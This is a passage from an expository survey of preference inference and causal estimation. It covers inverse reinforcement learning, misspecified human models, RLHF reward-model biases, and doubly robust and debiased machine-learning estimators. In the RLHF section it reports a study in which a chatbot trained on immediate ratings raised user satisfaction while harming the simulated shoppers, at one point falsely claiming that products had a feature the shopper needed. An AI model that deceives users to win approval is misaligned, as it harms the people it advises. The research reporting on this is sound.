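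In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) trained networks on artificial worlds of 1,024 places connected by actions that follow a rule, for example that "right" always undoes "left". If "left" leads from place 2 to place 1, the rule implies that "right" leads from 1 to 2. They left 5% of the moves out of training, though each could be deduced from the rule and the remaining moves. Networks given ordinary training, which shows them every place along a path, did no better than chance on the held-out moves. Larger networks, larger worlds and more computation did not help.

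They then hid the intermediate places, so the network had to predict where two moves in a row would lead. Average accuracy rose to 96% across three types of rule. Both methods used the same paths, and those paths are compatible with any outcome for the held-out moves. The improvement therefore came from a change in which solution the training favoured among those that fit the paths equally well.

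Detkov and Thomson found something similar when they trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about families. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never named a person's grandparent correctly, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" were right 73% of the time. The second wording comes close to stating the answer, but accuracy was still 50% in the artificial worlds, where the researchers could remove such shortcuts.

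These networks and worlds are small, so training that is much larger and more varied could still work as Huh and colleagues expect. The success of random walks supports their argument about variety but not the one about size. Hiding the intermediate places did not work for every rule, since no network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the starting place, even when the training paths were long enough to show it.

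## Inferring what people want from what they do

**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) is an attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers can check a network trained on orbits or board games against rules they already know, but they can't look up a person's true preferences. An engineer can make a car imitate an expert driver without knowing those preferences, but needs to know them to build a machine that pursues what people value.

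To work backwards from actions, IRL needs a model of how people choose. A common one, **Boltzmann rationality**, gives the probability that a person with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. Bayes' rule gives $P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$. For a single choice, $P(a \mid s, R)$ is the logit formula of economists' demand models, a connection that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops. The preferences $R$ are the latent variable, and the choice model $P(a \mid s, R)$ is the part that may be wrong.

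### Sweets in the cupboard

Suppose a woman eats sweets on 88% of the evenings when there are some in her cupboard, and regrets it each time. Using the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, we would infer that she prefers eating them by 2 units, because $e^2/(1+e^2) = 0.88$. A model with weakness of will might include a temptation term, which adds 3 units to the pull of any sweets within reach but isn't part of what she wants. We would then infer that she prefers not to eat them, by 1 unit, since $-1 + 3 = 2$. Both models predict 88%, so recording more of these evenings wouldn't help us choose between them. An assistant would restock the cupboard if it used the Boltzmann model, but not if it used the temptation model.

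Her grocery orders could help distinguish the two models. If nothing tempts her when she orders days ahead, the Boltzmann model predicts that she will choose sweets 88% of the time, and the temptation model predicts 27%. But even if she chooses them 27% of the time, her true preference for sweets may still be 2 units, and when ordering she may underestimate by 3 units how much she will enjoy them. That explanation fits both her orders and her evening choices, so somebody has to decide whether she makes her mistake when she orders or in the evening.

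### Any preferences can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ contains all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function $R$ into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Any $R$ can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

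A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and point out three explanations that fit any behaviour:

- the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational;
- the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst action.

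Any correct explanation already contains a program for the behaviour, because running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour. A few more lines turn that program into any of these three explanations, so in a reasonable programming language they are almost as short as the shortest explanation. An explanation also still fits the behaviour if the signs of both its planner and its reward function are reversed, which adds almost nothing to its length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

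Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than these three. It would have to account for how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. As support, they cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

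One assumption is enough to rule out the hypothesis that people always choose the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding such "normative assumptions", which can't be learned from observation alone. They note that people must already share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The sweets example is harder because a sensible person could believe either account, and the simpler one is the account without weakness of will.

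### Which errors are harmless

Some model of choice is unavoidable, so it matters how wrong the model can be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models can withstand, assuming unlimited data. A wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model is harmless, because it only multiplies every reward by the same number. If the person takes every action at least occasionally, and in each situation takes the best action more often than any other, the Boltzmann model also recovers the best course of action. A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error.

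The condition about frequent actions does not hold for the woman with the sweets, because she usually does what she would rather not do. Random slips have little effect on the inferred preference, but a regular weakness can reverse it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a more general condition. They define a distance $d$ between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all courses of action identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Let $f$ be the assumed model of choice and $g$ the true one. If $f$ gives the same behaviour only for reward functions at distance 0, as the Boltzmann model does, then the error is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ exactly when

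$$g = f \circ t \quad\text{for some } t \text{ with } d(R, t(R)) \le \epsilon \text{ for every } R.$$

In words, a person with preferences $R$ must behave exactly as the model says someone with the slightly different preferences $t(R)$ would.

Many small errors fail this test, including errors in how much people discount the future. Suppose a student values a qualification at 100, but multiplies this by 0.90 because it comes a year after the work. She puts the burden of the work at 88, so her preference for enrolling has a strength of $90 - 88 = 2$. An analyst who knows the 100 but assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer a burden of 93, which fits her preference perfectly because $95 - 93 = 2$. But if a planning system later combines this burden with the correct factor, it will get $90 - 93 = -3$ and advise her not to enrol. With a benefit of 10,000 and a burden of 8,998, assuming 0.901 instead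 of 0.90 would be enough to reverse the advice.

Assuming a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct conclusions about preferences. A 2024 theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that if the assumed factor is wrong by any amount, and actions make any difference to what happens, no error bound below 0.5 holds for all reward functions. In 2022, they had thought that a nearly correct factor would presumably be enough.

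The same is true of a wrong belief about what actions do. In a version of their example, a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right moves them straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards a step to the right and the second penalizes it.

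These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Prior knowledge can rule out the bad cases. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one event carries any reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also shows that tiny specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but it proves that under certain assumptions the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that many of the results need a technical condition that may not hold in practice.

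Simulations suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inferences far more than the biases did. Some biases even made preferences easier to infer when the learner modelled those biases correctly.

### Missing information, long plans and bad habits

In a companion to Steinhardt's post on latent variables, Steinhardt and Evans describe how such errors could arise in records of everyday behavior. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a model that assumes people know everything will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a model may infer that they enjoy resetting them. A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the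 example of a shopper who couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper product and so seems to value the flashy packaging of the one they bought. In the most extreme case, the model infers the opposite of the true preferences.

Medical records often omit things the doctor saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these omissions can make good decisions look poor. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

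Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. A person who discounts by a constant factor per day would start at once or never. But suppose Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$, a pattern called **hyperbolic discounting**. If doing the work is worth $-1$ to her and brings a reward worth 20 nine days later, starting today is worth $20/10 - 1 = 1$, and starting tomorrow is worth $20/11 - 1/2 \approx 1.3$. The same comparison holds every day, so she puts the work off until the deadline.

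After Alice had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her valuing finishing at less than the effort it took. When she then finished, the model attributed her whole record to random noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

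Long plans make it hard to infer what people want, even when those people are rational. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they like boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but gets a few details wrong could score lower. A more realistic theory of how the person works may not make up the difference. Steinhardt and Evans point out that language models without grammatical structure have predicted text better than models with it. The data may also leave out the goal, as when internet records show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

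Their hardest case is Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations, so it nearly meets Steinhardt's criterion for a good latent variable, but it may still be wrong about what Bob values.

### Reward models trained on human ratings

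Developers of chatbots infer preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a **reward model** learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ with probability

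$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_0))}},$$

where $r$ is the inferred reward.

Ratings reflect what people notice as well as what they value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value the rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is the effect of a habit such as favouring a familiar format. A near-even vote may mean the two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few people spot.

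Uneven attention can make a model rank answers wrongly even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, and raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52%, and B to C 65%, because C's flaw is obvious only beside B. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit orders the answers by their total wins. A's percentages total 104 and B's total 113, so the fit puts B first. More votes would not change this. Xing proves that one cannot in general separate value, attention and habit using such comparisons.

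Xing found cycles larger than chance would produce in real chatbot votes from the website Chatbot Arena. No single score per chatbot can represent such cycles, so the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for these votes. The cycles don't show that attention is the cause, since they can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

Other experiments have measured what reward models learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1%, and their miscalibration rates for vague and jargon-filled answers exceeded 50%. The study traced these biases to an imbalance between the answers people had chosen and rejected in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise describes surface cues that predict the chosen answer in such data, so a reward model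 that uses them fits the data well.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement because the researchers set the true value of each outcome themselves. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers, who scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked a feature they needed, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' true score fell below zero. In one case it falsely told a shopper that two products had the 8K resolution they wanted. When raters saw the simulated result of the purchase before rating, the true score rose and ended above zero. A language model played the shoppers and raters during training, so the size of the effect may differ for real people, though training on the later ratings also did better in a user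 study.

Ratings do better when people can see what matters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked people to rate short clips of simulated control tasks. Systems trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than systems trained on ratings computed from the true reward.

### Better models, more evidence and asking people

One response is to model human error in more detail, as the hyperbolic model did for Alice. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a person's behaviour to infer how their memory fails. However, it assumes that the person and the learner both know how the environment works, and it says its memory model is probably too simple for real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people's habits stay fixed while the system observes them.

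A richer model doesn't always identify people's preferences, even when it is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to determine the best course of action. This result applies directly to temptation and procrastination, where a better model of error would be most useful.

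Other evidence can supply some of what choices leave out. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried more information about the size of a difference than the choices alone did. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when raters have different values, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of preferences, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Ratings made after the outcome, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, help when the rater's mistake was a bad prediction.

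Asking people also helps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes correcting a robot's inferred rewards with targeted explanations from people. Steinhardt and Evans mention the related idea of giving most weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they say turning it into a safe, practical algorithm remains difficult.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. The woman might say she wants to stop eating sweets when she only thinks she ought to, and what people say they value can change with the order of the questions. Relying on her answer means assuming that she is sincere and understands herself reasonably well. For a question about sweets, that assumption is much more plausible than assuming she wants whatever she eats.

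## Estimators that stay correct when one of two models is wrong

A small error in a model of how people choose can reverse the preferences inferred from it. Estimates of average treatment effects are easier to protect from modeling errors. An analyst can model both who gets the treatment and the outcomes, then combine the two models so that the estimate stays correct if either one is right.

### Combining the two models

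Suppose we want to estimate the average outcome if everyone got a treatment, $\mu = E[Y_1]$, but we observe $Y_1$ only for treated people. (Estimating $E[Y_0]$ the same way and subtracting gives the average effect.) Assume for now that the recorded characteristics $X$ include every confounder, and that people with any value of $X$ have some chance of treatment. That chance, $\pi(X) = P(T=1 \mid X)$, is the propensity score that Dehejia and Wahba used for matching. The **outcome model** estimates $m(X) = E[Y \mid T=1, X]$, the average outcome of treated people with characteristics $X$. We write $\hat\pi$ and $\hat m$ for the fitted versions.

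Either model can produce an estimate by itself. We can average the predictions $\hat m(X)$ over everyone, treated or not. Or we can divide each treated person's outcome by $\hat\pi(X)$, a method that Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952. A treated person who had a 20% chance of treatment then counts as five people, to make up for the four similar people who went untreated.

The **augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator** (AIPW) uses both:

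$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat m(X_i) + \frac{T_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\right].$$

It starts from the predictions for everyone and then adds an estimate of how far off they are, based on the weighted errors among treated people. To find its bias, consider people with the same $X$ and treat the fitted functions as fixed. A share $\pi$ of these people get the treatment, and their average outcome is $m$, so the average of the bracket is $\hat m + (\pi/\hat\pi)(m - \hat m)$. Subtracting the right answer, $m$, and averaging over $X$ gives

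$$\text{bias} = E\left[\frac{(\pi - \hat\pi)(m - \hat m)}{\hat\pi}\right].$$

The estimator's bias is an average of the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right everywhere. An estimator with this property is called doubly robust.

Suppose a population has two equal groups, A and B. People in A have an 80% chance of treatment and an outcome of 4 if treated, while people in B have a 20% chance and an outcome of 8. If everyone were treated, the mean outcome would be 6, but the average among treated people is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 8 = 4.8$, because 80% of them come from A. An analyst who ignores the groups might predict an outcome of 4.8 or use a propensity of 0.5 for everyone.

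| Outcome model | Propensities | Average in A | Average in B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (4.8, 4.8) | Right (0.8, 0.2) | 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 | 4.8 + 3.2 = 8 | 6 |
| Right (4, 8) | Wrong (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong (4.8, 4.8) | Wrong (0.5, 0.5) | 4.8 − 1.28 = 3.52 | 4.8 + 1.28 = 6.08 | 4.8 |

In practice both models are usually a little wrong, and combining them can still help. With predictions of 4.4 and 7.2 and propensities of 0.75 and 0.25, the outcome model alone gives 5.8, weighting alone gives 5.33, and the combination gives 5.91. But the formula also divides by $\hat\pi$. If the analyst keeps these predictions and gets the propensity in A right, but estimates the one in B as 0.02 instead of 0.2, the estimate rises to 9.6, which is higher than anyone's outcome.

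### Influence functions and targeted maximum likelihood

Kang and Schafer (2007) recount in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed the estimator in 1976 for surveys whose designers had set the selection probabilities and so knew them. In 1994, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version for regressions with missing data, where the analyst has to estimate the probabilities.

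The theory behind their version relies on **influence functions**. Imagine replacing a tiny fraction $\epsilon$ of the population with copies of one person. The influence function is the resulting change in the target, divided by $\epsilon$. If the target is a plain average of 6, copies of someone with a value of 10 raise it by $4\epsilon$, so that person's influence is 4. For the mean outcome under treatment, the influence of a person with data $(X, T, Y)$ is

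$$\varphi = m(X) + \frac{T}{\pi(X)}\big(Y - m(X)\big) - \mu.$$

We can use the influence function $\varphi$ to correct a first estimate. If we average the predictions of a slightly wrong outcome model, the error in the result is roughly minus the sample average of the estimated $\varphi$. Adding that average to the result gives exactly the AIPW formula. The same correction works for many other targets, each with its own influence function.

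The spread of $\varphi$ also gives the standard error. In the two-group example, if everyone in a group has the same outcome, $\varphi$ is −2 in A and 2 in B, so the standard error with 1,000 people is $2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.06$. Weighting alone has a standard error of about 0.37, even when the propensities are correct, because the few treated people in B each get a weight of five.

**Targeted maximum likelihood**, which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, makes the correction inside the outcome model instead of adding it at the end. In a simple version, the analyst adds a multiple of $1/\hat\pi(X)$ to each prediction and chooses the multiple so that the weighted errors among treated people sum to zero. The correction term is then zero, so the estimate is the average of the adjusted predictions.

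In the example with correct propensities and a prediction of 4.8 for everyone, the right multiple is 0.384. The adjusted predictions are $4.8 + 0.384/0.8 = 5.28$ in A and $4.8 + 0.384/0.2 = 6.72$ in B. Their average is 6, which is exactly right, but the predictions for both groups are still wrong. The method adjusts the outcome model to estimate the average, so an analyst who reads the adjusted predictions as facts about A and B will be misled.

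This approach can keep estimates within possible values. If the outcome is yes or no and the outcome model produces only probabilities, the average of its predictions must lie between 0 and 1. Weighting can produce estimates outside that range. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, describe a simulated sample of 1,000 in which a person with an observed outcome had an estimated propensity below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, and that person's had been 1, the basic weighted estimate of the proportion would have been more than 17.

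### Why slow learning can be good enough

Analysts often want to estimate $\pi$ and $m$ with flexible machine-learning methods instead of assuming straight lines. These methods smooth or shrink their estimates to avoid fitting noise, so their errors usually fall more slowly than sampling error, which falls at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If the final estimate relies only on an outcome model fitted this way, the model's error carries over directly into that estimate.

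Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016; journal version 2018) showed how to avoid this for a wide range of targets in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. They call the method "double" because it solves two prediction problems. In their main example, the outcome is a treatment effect times the treatment $D$, plus an unknown function of $X$, plus noise. One learner predicts the treatment from $X$ and another predicts the outcome from $X$. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. As with AIPW, the bias depends on the product of two errors.

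Suppose each learner's typical error is $n^{-0.3}$, with outcomes on a scale where sampling error is about $1/\sqrt n$.

| Sample size | Sampling error | Each learner's error | Product of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

With the outcome model alone, the bias could be 6 times the sampling error at 10,000 people and 16 times at a million, so confidence intervals would get worse as the data grew. The product of the two models' errors is 0.4 times the sampling error at 10,000 people and 0.25 times at a million, so it matters less as the data grows. In general, both errors only need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because their product then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. One model's error can also shrink more slowly if the other's shrinks fast enough to compensate.

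This argument holds only if both learners approach the right functions. If one approaches a wrong function, the product of their errors shrinks only as fast as the other's error. The estimate still converges to the right answer, but usually too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) propose an estimator whose intervals can be valid in this case too, in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*.

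Another problem arises if a learner makes predictions for the same people it learned from. In the extreme case, it memorises every treated person's outcome. The errors $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ are then all zero among the treated, so the AIPW correction disappears however bad the predictions are for everyone else. **Cross-fitting** prevents this:

1. Divide the people at random into, say, five groups.
2. For each group, fit both models on the other four.
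3. Use those models to calculate the bracket in the AIPW formula for each person in the group.
4. Average over everyone.

No person's outcome affects their own predictions, and all the data still contribute to both steps. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested the two ingredients separately. They took the characteristics of 9,915 people from a study of American retirement accounts and simulated who was eligible for an account and how much wealth each household had. The true average effect of eligibility on wealth was about $6,889. They used random forests, which average many decision trees, for both models and repeated the exercise 10,000 times.

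| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, cross-fitted | $595 | 83% |
| Weighting alone, cross-fitted | $756 | 85% |
| AIPW without cross-fitting | $142 | 91% |
| AIPW with cross-fitting | $47 | 94.5% |

The comparison favors the first two methods, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates, which an analyst with one dataset would not know. Cross-fitting mattered much more in another of their simulations, where the true effect was zero and only six of the 200 instruments affected the treatment. Without cross-fitting, a learner based on decision trees gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of its 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

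Researchers can rarely tell from real data whether the learners are accurate enough. Ahrens and colleagues warn that popular methods with default settings may not meet the $n^{-1/4}$ condition, and that no known method meets it for completely unrestricted functions of many variables. They re-estimated how much a hospital admission raises what Americans pay for medical care. For one group of patients, one survey round after the round of their admission, double machine learning gave an estimate of \$937. An established doubly robust estimator with simple linear and logistic models gave \$2,534. Both standard errors were a little over \$400, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

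### When no estimator can do better

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (2023) sets up a way to determine whether a better formula could eliminate the product of errors. It considers an analyst who has estimates from black-box learners and knows how accurate they are, but assumes nothing else about the true functions. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves that with a yes-or-no treatment, in the kind of model Chernozhukov and colleagues used as their main example, no estimator can improve on double machine learning's worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

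This is because many possible processes are compatible with what such an analyst knows. Some of them have treatment effects that differ by about the product of the errors, and the analyst can't reliably tell them apart from the data. Doing better therefore requires a further assumption. Bonvini and colleagues show that under a certain smoothness assumption, their estimator can converge much faster than AIPW, and no estimator could converge faster. An analyst who wrongly assumes this smoothness loses that guarantee.

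### Two slightly wrong models

In 2007, Kang and Schafer tested doubly robust estimators in a case where both models were wrong but looked fine. They simulated people with four hidden characteristics, which determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The true mean outcome was 210, with a mean of 200 among the half of people whose outcomes were observed and 220 among the rest. They then fitted a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model using only distorted versions of the four characteristics.

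Nothing would have alarmed this analyst. In a typical sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation and a plot of its errors showed no obvious problem. The predictions of each wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right one. Yet the results over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people were very different:

| Method, with wrong models | Average bias | Root-mean-square error | Median error |
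|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | −0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Weighting alone | 5.1 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| AIPW | −21.0 | 157.2 | 5.3 |
| Outcome model fitted with weights | −3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Outcome model with propensity categories added | −1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

When both models were wrong, the last three methods, which use both, all did worse than the outcome model alone. When either model was right, AIPW worked as the theory predicts. Kang and Schafer concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one" in at least some settings.

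AIPW's large errors came mostly from a few enormous weights. When Robins and colleagues repeated the simulation, one person in one sample had an estimated weight of 17,068, when the true weight was about 39. The AIPW estimate for that sample was −2,213. Such extreme samples dominate the averages, so even 1,000 samples are too few to measure AIPW's bias reliably here. But its median error, which a few extreme samples barely affect, was also more than four times that of the outcome model.

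Robins and colleagues argued that the outcome model had succeeded through luck or cherry-picking. They kept the same simulated people but swapped whose outcomes were missing. In samples of 1,000, the outcome model alone now had a root-mean-square error of 5.2, while the doubly robust estimators had errors of 3.0 to 3.4. They noted that Robins and Naisyin Wang had warned in 2000 about highly variable weights. With such weights, they wrote, an analyst usually can't tell from the data which estimator to trust, and should either not estimate the mean or show how much the answer changes across many versions of both models.

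Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied cherry-picking the example. They had modelled it on a real study of dieting among teenagers and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They explained that the outcome model did well because its errors happened to cancel. Its predictions for people with missing outcomes were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the ends. This supports Robins and colleagues on the main point, since no analyst could have known in advance that the errors would cancel.

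Another commentator, Zhiqiang Tan, changed one of the distorted characteristics so that the outcome model explained about 99% of the variation among observed people but predicted badly for the others. Kang and Schafer replied that plotting the model's errors against the estimated propensities makes the problem obvious. After they added terms for the propensity to the outcome model, it did as well as any of Tan's estimators. They therefore think an analyst should always look at the propensities but need not always use them as weights. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe a long-standing division between statisticians who model outcomes and those who weight. They suggest a compromise that weights people with moderate propensities and relies on the outcome model for people with very small ones.

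People who invent or criticize a method can be accused of cherry-picking when they design the simulations that test it. A data-analysis competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference avoided this by having one team create the datasets and others submit the methods. Vincent Dorie, Jennifer Hill and colleagues reported results from 30 entries. They found most consistently that methods with a flexible outcome model did better than methods without one, whether or not they also used propensities. The datasets combined real characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. Because they recorded every confounder, the competition tested how well methods adjust for known confounders, but not whether they can handle hidden ones.

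### Known probabilities that the likelihood ignores

The dispute over weights is also partly philosophical. In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a problem in which a Bayesian who ignores known treatment probabilities can reach badly wrong conclusions.

Suppose a trial assigns treatment by computer, with a probability $\pi(X)$ that depends on the patient's genome $X$ in a known but very irregular way. Half of patients have a probability of 0.8 and half have 0.2. If treated, 40% of the first half would survive and 80% of the second, so the true survival rate under treatment is 60%. No two patients have the same genome. With survival as the outcome, the likelihood of one patient's data is

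$$\underbrace{\pi(X)^T\,(1-\pi(X))^{1-T}}_{\text{known}} \;\times\; \underbrace{m(X)^{TY}\,(1-m(X))^{T(1-Y)}}_{\text{depends on survival}}.$$

The first part contains nothing unknown, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that a Bayesian whose prior treats $m$ and $\pi$ as unrelated must therefore reach the same conclusion about survival whatever the probabilities were. The same is true of any method that obeys the **likelihood principle**, the rule that the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data.

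Suppose the Bayesian's model of survival cannot pick up such an irregular pattern in the genome, and so assumes that untreated patients would on average have done as well as treated ones if they had been treated. Among treated patients, 48% survive. The posterior interval is roughly 44% to 52% with 1,000 patients and 47% to 49% with 10,000, so more data makes the Bayesian more certain of a wrong answer. Weighting each treated patient by $1/\pi(X)$ requires no model of survival. Its estimates centre on 60%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 patients and 1.4 for 10,000.

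Robins and Ritov proved that no method that obeys the likelihood principle can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size for every possible pair of functions $m$ and $\pi$. Weighting can provide this guarantee if the known probabilities never come too close to zero.

The most practical Bayesian answer is to let the prior for survival depend on the treatment probability. In the example, a Bayesian who compares patients with $\pi = 0.8$ and patients with $\pi = 0.2$ will quickly learn the rates of 40% and 80% and conclude that the average is 60%. Such a prior is reasonable if the people who set the probabilities knew something about patients' chances of survival. Otherwise, a Bayesian who believes survival and treatment probability are unrelated has no reason to use it, except that it makes the estimate reliable. Robins and Larry Wasserman concluded in 2000 that good performance over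 repeated samples can conflict severely with the likelihood principle.

*From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) cites estimators that Bayesian statisticians proposed for this problem in 2007 and a 2010 paper that questioned whether Bayesian inference is really weak here. *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference*, a 2020 paper cited in the review *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), builds the propensity score into the prior for the outcome model, which gives accurate inference under weaker conditions than a standard prior requires. Targeted maximum likelihood similarly puts the propensity score into the outcome model.

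A different answer is that the worst case is contrived. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains that the proof uses a new distribution for each sample size, so irregular that patients similar enough to compare almost never appear in the same sample. A Bayesian who thinks that survival varies fairly smoothly with the genome need not worry about such distributions. This is a good defence when real knowledge supports the smoothness assumption. But treatment probabilities may vary irregularly for ordinary reasons, such as complicated eligibility rules, and using the known probabilities takes little effort.

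The example implies that an effect can be identified and still be impossible to estimate with any guaranteed accuracy from a finite sample. This can happen with data from outside randomised trials, where nobody knows $\pi$ and weighting loses its guarantee. In a randomised trial the analyst knows $\pi$ by design, so the problem does not arise.

### What both models can miss

All these results assume that the records include every confounder. If nobody had recorded which group people belonged to in the two-group example, the correct propensity given the records would be 0.5 for everyone, and the correct prediction for treated people would be 4.8. Both models would be correct about the recorded data and would pass any test on held-out cases, but AIPW would give 4.8 instead of 6. Double robustness would not help, because it protects against fitting $\pi$ or $m$ badly, and both would be fitted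 perfectly. Unrecorded confounders are a likely reason why doubly robust estimates mostly missed the trial's result in LaLonde's original sample of men.

The target must also be identified. Ahrens and colleagues stress that double machine learning is useful only after the analyst has defined the target and understood the assumptions that connect it to the data. An average outcome under treatment is identified if there is no hidden confounding. A buyer's utility function and the efficiency of O'Hagan's machine usually are not identified, so this kind of correction cannot recover them.

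### Correcting a predictor with a checked sample

**Prediction-powered inference** is a recent use of the same idea, in a setting where the analyst controls the probabilities. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for researchers who have a machine-learning system's predictions for a very large number of cases and the true answers for a few. With $N$ unchecked cases $\tilde X_j$, $n$ checked cases $(X_i, Y_i)$ and a predictor $f$, the estimate of the average is

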